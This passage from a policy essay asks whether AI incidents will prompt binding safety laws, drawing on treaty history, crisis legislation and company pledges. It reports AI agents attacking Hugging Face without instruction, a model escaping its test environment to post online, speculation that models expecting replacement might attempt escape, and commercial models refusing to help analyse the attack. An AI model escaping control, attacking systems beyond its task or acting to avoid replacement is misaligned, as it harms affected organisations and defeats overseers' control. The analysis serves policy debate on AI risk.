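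The Montreal Protocol also restricted a profitable industry, but DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs. A company that stops building more capable general-purpose models has no obvious substitute of equal value, although it could earn more from existing models and from specialised ones. This makes a limit on building such models closer to the failed Swiss amendment on reactor safety than to the Montreal Protocol.

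### Rivalry and the Cold War agreements

The argument that rivalry rules out both treaties starts with what leaders believe they could lose. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after returning from Shenzhen. If he believes this, no economic benefit could compensate the United States for coming second, and China has the same reason to refuse a limit that would leave it permanently behind. Neither country could be sure that the other was complying. Even a duty to notify is risky, because a report could reveal how capable a secret model is, or which weakness in a widely used program its agents exploited.

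Rival governments have made binding agreements to notify each other of dangerous incidents before. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line in 1963. In 1971 they signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They still distrusted and competed with each other, but each wanted to avoid a war caused by a misread accident, and notification served that purpose. The US–China incident channel resembles the 1963 line. A short treaty requiring the two governments to use it would be the equivalent of the 1971 agreement.

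The history of arms control suggests that binding limits on AI would be hard to agree and enforce. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused to accept inspection on those terms. The two countries did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The United States now considers itself ahead in AI, and satellites can find a data centre but cannot identify the model inside it. Even a signed ban can fail without verification. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

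Still, the missile treaties show that rivals can eventually agree to limits. Those treaties became possible as monitoring improved and each side lost hope of a decisive advantage. Research on verification could improve monitoring of AI even if governments distrust each other. Whether they lose hope of a decisive advantage depends on how the AI race develops. A notification treaty requires neither change, because each government would benefit from the warnings it received even if it doubted that it was receiving all of them.

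## Is it reasonable to count on a triggering incident?

Some people who work on AI safety expect governments to pass adequate laws only after an AI system does serious damage, and a few say they hope for a small disaster that would bring this about. Their expectation rests on five premises:

- An incident happens before AI causes irreversible harm.
- People understand the incident as a failure of AI safety.
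- Lawmakers respond with a binding law.
- The law addresses the larger danger as well as the incident.
- The law keeps its force for as long as the danger lasts.

The conclusion depends on all five. For example, Congress could pass a law on password security within weeks of a frightening incident, and developers could still lose control of a more capable system later.

### Five premises at 70 per cent

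Suppose each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true and the premises are independent, so the truth of one doesn't change the odds of another. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. For an even chance overall, each premise would need a probability of about 87 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and 70 per cent is only an illustration.

The premises are unlikely to be independent, since a common cause can make several of them true together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that officials and the public are well prepared when the incident comes. If they are, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if not, only 50 per cent. Each premise still has a 70 per cent chance on average, but the chance that all five are true rises to ½ × (0.9^5 + 0.5^5), or about 31 per cent. If the premises were always either all true or all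 false, that chance would be 70 per cent.

Dependence between the premises can also lower their combined probability. An incident early enough to be survivable is likely to be small, and small incidents put less pressure on legislators. A law passed in a hurry may also be narrow. If each of these effects cuts one premise's chance from 70 to 60 per cent, the combined probability falls to 0.7^3 × 0.6^2 ≈ 0.12.

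Splitting a forecast into many steps tends to make the outcome look unlikely, because people rarely give any step a 99 per cent chance. The calculation also assumes a single incident. With three independent incidents, the chance that at least one leads to adequate law would be 1 − (1 − 0.168)^3 ≈ 0.42. But many of the same opponents and much of the same confusion would remain from one incident to the next, so the true gain would be smaller. Legislatures can also act without any incident, as California did. The 17 per cent is a reason not to wait for an incident, not an estimate of the chance that adequate law will ever exist.

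### Timing

The way companies now build AI makes early incidents fairly likely. Developers retrain and replace their models often, and a model can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. A system that overestimates its abilities, or that expects its developer to replace it soon, might make a clumsy attempt to escape long before any system could succeed. The intrusions of 2026 fit this pattern, since the agents could break into companies but not stay hidden.

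Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less hopeful. They expect that if anyone builds AI far more capable than humans, it will kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that such a system would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. They also doubt that harm grows in proportion to ability, so AI might go from harmless to unstoppable without causing an obvious disaster in between.

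One researcher who shares their pessimism guessed there was a 12 per cent chance of an AI disaster roughly as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly. The researcher called such figures unstable, and they deserve little weight. IST's *Q&A*, an interview with researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a less extreme scenario in which people lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly. The researchers want governments to track the early signs before the loss of control becomes irreversible.

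Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems could cause visible disasters first, so their argument doesn't rule out a warning. But a warning also has to leave enough time for a law to take effect. Congress needed 512 days to act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the audits in the Illinois law won't start until 2028. An incident alarming enough to prompt a law would probably have to come at least two years before the danger it warns of.

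### Rival readings of the same incident

The Hugging Face break-in is about as clear an AI incident as advocates could expect. OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and no human had told them to attack anyone. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, calls it a clear example of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue a goal in ways their operators never intended.

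Others drew different conclusions within a day of OpenAI's admission, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected an ordinary control failure in OpenAI's testing laboratory. He thought the company's description of its system as "highly isolated" was either an excuse or marketing. Raj Ananthanpillai, the founder of Trua, saw a need for better online credentials, because the agents had used stolen ones. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted AI models with fewer restrictions. Commercial American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, so they had used a Chinese model they could run themselves.

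These readings are compatible, since a badly run laboratory can also have a misaligned model. But Williams's reading supports laws setting security standards for laboratories, while Delangue's supports public help for open models. Neither gives a legislator much reason to restrict how capable a model may become.

Legislators had also ignored several earlier warnings. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists some of them:

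- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful attacks. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
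- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. The disclosure was in a 244-page document.

The essay suggests that the July break-in attracted more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. It also made a better story, and the author concedes that OpenAI's agents showed a new level of skill by finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw. These explanations are hard to separate. But if how a company presents an incident matters as much as the author suspects, a developer that wanted to avoid new laws could describe its next incident in dull terms to attract less attention.

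A campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. In the campaigner's hypothetical example, an AI system that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals first blame power cuts and faulty software updates, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether hospitals should have kept the patients alive.

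The campaigner offers ChatGPT as an example of a warning that worked. They had thought for years about whether machines could master language, so they understood its significance at once and left another career to work on AI. One person's reaction is weak evidence about how the public would respond to a disaster. However, the argument is consistent with Birkland's later view that an event starts a dispute about causes, which organised groups then try to win.

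### Criteria for a successful warning

Researchers who want an immediate halt to developing more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for a warning event that leads to effective action. The event has to be likely, come in time, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public must also see AI as the cause and turn against further development, and advocates must have a policy ready. The researchers found weaknesses in every type of incident they examined.

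| Possible incident | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with AI | Investigators might never establish the role of AI; governments might want more AI to help them respond |
| AI in military command | The armed forces keep much of it secret and value the advantage it brings |
| Armed robots that police or fight civilians | People get used to each small step; they may blame the police or the manufacturer |
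| AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services | Many people already expect such attacks; companies offer AI as the defence |

Two older cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life makes a stronger impression than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut the electricity of about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company suspended its pipeline, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and the White House became involved. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but the American one disrupted more people's daily lives. The Hugging Face break-in was technically impressive but inconvenienced almost nobody, so by that measure it was a weak warning.

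The researchers conclude that there may well be no incident that produces an appropriate response. But they judge incidents by whether each would lead to a halt, which is a very demanding test. An incident could fail several of their criteria and still help pass a law on incident reporting.

### Pressure on lawmakers

American politicians of both parties reacted to the break-in. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not bring regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed regulators. Security officials, including the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency, had also become worried.

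According to a 2026 argument, AI should move politicians more than earlier risks did because it threatens their own lives. Legislators could wait for a disaster before regulating oil tankers or medicines, but a single AI disaster might kill everyone. Politicians who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war. The argument's precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

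The comparison with nuclear weapons can support the opposite conclusion, since governments responded to the weapons' power by building thousands of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point with a mathematical model of a race to build AI as capable as humans. In the model, a larger possible disaster hardly affects a competitor's decision to deploy first, because every competitor shares the harm whoever causes it. A warning shot can even speed up the race if competitors rate their own prospects above their rivals'. It slows the race only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make developers liable for the damage they cause.

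The model doesn't predict whether legislators will impose such liability. If its assumptions are right, companies won't slow down enough on their own, which strengthens the case for a law. Events in 2026 only partly fit that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, and on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, which is a real sacrifice for the company but interrupts the race only briefly.

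Federal policy changed less than the public statements did. An executive order in June had invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, but ruled out a mandatory licence. Nearly five months after the break-in, Congress had not passed any of the bills that followed it. The incident clearly moved legislators to investigate and draft bills, which carries far less political risk for them than voting against an industry or their own president.

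### Laws that fit only the last accident

Even a law passed quickly after an incident may deal with the wrong danger. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. From 2006 American airports made passengers take off their shoes for screening, and mostly kept the rule until 2025. The rule dealt with one way of carrying a bomb, and an attacker could choose another.

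The same mistake could happen in AI law. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear disaster to involve a system much weaker than the ones they fear most. Suppose a terrorist tricks an AI model into helping design a pathogen. Companies could reply that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Either argument would speed up the development of more capable systems.

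Yudkowsky and Soares also cite gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. They argue that even a small chance that this work caused the COVID-19 pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet in August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the origin of the virus remains in dispute. Still, a ban would have affected few researchers and cost little, so the lack of one is discouraging.

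The July break-in should have made the gaps in existing AI rules obvious. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most of these rules do not cover the models companies use internally. One of the models in the break-in was unreleased. The shutdown bill that followed might not apply to a similar test, so legislators can fail to cover even the kind of incident they are responding to.

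Some laws address more than the event that helped pass them. The 1962 drug amendments did so because Senator Kefauver's bill already covered more than the danger of thalidomide. Advocates of AI safety could do the same by drafting a bill that covers systems more dangerous than the one involved in the incident.

The American invasion of Iraq is the most extreme example of a response that went beyond its cause. Iraq's government had no part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. A group of foreign policy specialists had argued since the late 1990s that the United States should overthrow that government, but George W. Bush campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy and at first paid them little attention. After the attacks, members of the group who served in his administration won the argument. The public did not demand an invasion until the administration began to campaign for one.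 Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban.

But Iraq is a poor model. The administration justified the invasion partly with weapons Iraq did not have, the occupation went badly, and the failure later damaged many politicians who had supported the war. AI safety advocates would run a similar risk if they blamed an incident on a danger it did not demonstrate.

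People who want to build AI faster to stay ahead of China could also use a crisis as easily as people who want to slow it down, and they might benefit first. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that the United States should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and would then have to help defend the organisations that had relied on them.

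### How long safety rules last

The Dodd-Frank Act shows how a law passed after a crisis can weaken once the crisis is over. Congress passed it in 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. It set stricter rules for bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. The rules were meant to reduce the risk that large institutions pose to the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*.

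Critics came to see parts of the new regulation as an overcorrection (Congressional Research Service, *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*). In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate approved the change by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159 (*"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted*, a note on a New York University website). The new threshold affected about two dozen bank holding companies, but the law firm Cadwalader, in *Bank Deregulation Bill Becomes Law*, called the changes "targeted, but not sweeping".

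Most of Dodd-Frank therefore survived, which supports the view that crisis laws last. But the part Congress removed may have mattered. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and people still disagree about whether the older rules would have saved it.

European legislators weakened part of the AI Act before that part took effect. The act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but amendments in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready. That is a reasonable ground for some delay, but the postponement also shows that industry can keep arguing about a statute after it passes. Because no disaster led to these duties, the delay is better evidence about AI regulation in general than about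 laws prompted by a crisis.

| Rule or pledge | Adopted | Weakened | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | 2010 | 2018 | Congress |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | 2024 | July 2026 | European Parliament and member states |
| President Biden's order on AI | October 2023 | January 2025, when President Trump revoked it | The president |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | The company's board |

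In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an escape clause. The clause at first applied only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 it also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection.

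In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. One of its executives said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to delay an extremely capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

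Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they welcome its new risk reports, which also cover some internal models. But they add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. Their point is persuasive, because a law that bound every developer would remove the company's main reason for dropping the pledge.

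Nine months later, without the pledge, Anthropic did pause some releases. A company's written promises may therefore be a poor guide, in either direction, to what it will do. This matters for the law because the California and New York statutes let a company reduce its legal duty somewhat by rewriting its own framework.

Statutes have mostly lasted longer than pledges and executive orders, because a legislature has to vote in public to weaken a statute. The four cases in the table differ too much to support a firm rule. If AI develops as fast as many developers expect, a law that kept most of its force for eight years, as Dodd-Frank did, might last through the most dangerous period. But a three-year delay in applying a law would also do more harm at that pace.

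### Legislating now

Advocates can try to get laws passed before another incident. This avoids the problems of timing and interpretation, and Yudkowsky and Soares favour it because they think the existing evidence is strong enough. The campaigner for a pause adds that legislators and the public will understand an incident only if someone has already explained the danger to them. Campaigning now would therefore be worthwhile even for someone sure that an incident was coming.

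Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, stronger risk assessments that cover internal models, and measures to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that he presents these as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption of state laws. It still calls Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so a law modelled on them would not satisfy the company's critics.

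Laws passed without a triggering incident have mostly required only what companies were already willing to do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn against overregulating AI in the short term. They want governments to first build up their ability to act, through measures that reduce risk without slowing innovation much. They do not recommend waiting for a disaster, and warn that once the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

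### Preparing text for a later window

Writing a text in advance takes little work and could make several of the five premises more likely to hold. Its drafters can cover internal models and dangerous tests without the pressure of a crisis. If preparation raised the chances of correct interpretation and adequate content from 70 to 90 per cent each, the combined probability would rise from 17 to about 28 per cent, assuming the premises are independent. That would still be a poor basis for a plan that relied on an incident.

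Draft laws go out of date, especially if they define dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Someone has to revise them and keep legislators willing to sponsor them, possibly for years. Advocates who wait that long may be tempted to exaggerate each new incident. As a safeguard, they could publish, with the draft, a description of the events that would justify each of its powers. A modest incident could then justify an inspection, for example, while suspending training would need much stronger evidence.

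### Using small incidents to build institutions

Governments can also use minor incidents to create the organisations that a stronger law would need. For example, less than a week after OpenAI's admission, CNAS recommended mandatory incident reports that cover internal models, more research on alignment, and government evaluation of powerful models before their release. According to CNAS, companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026, and no government body oversaw them.

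CNAS also wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main group of technical experts on advanced AI. The center's budget is about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Several think tanks recommend between $59 million and $100 million. A larger staff could investigate incidents independently, so the public would not have to rely on a company's account of its own failure. It could also advise Congress on which rules would have prevented the failure.

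An agency without legal powers can only advise, and politicians may fund it instead of regulating anyone. They could also cut its budget once attention fades. But this strategy can work after a much smaller incident than the others require. An incident too small to produce a law on frontier AI might still lead Congress to spend another $50 million, and the staff it paid for would be at work before the next incident.
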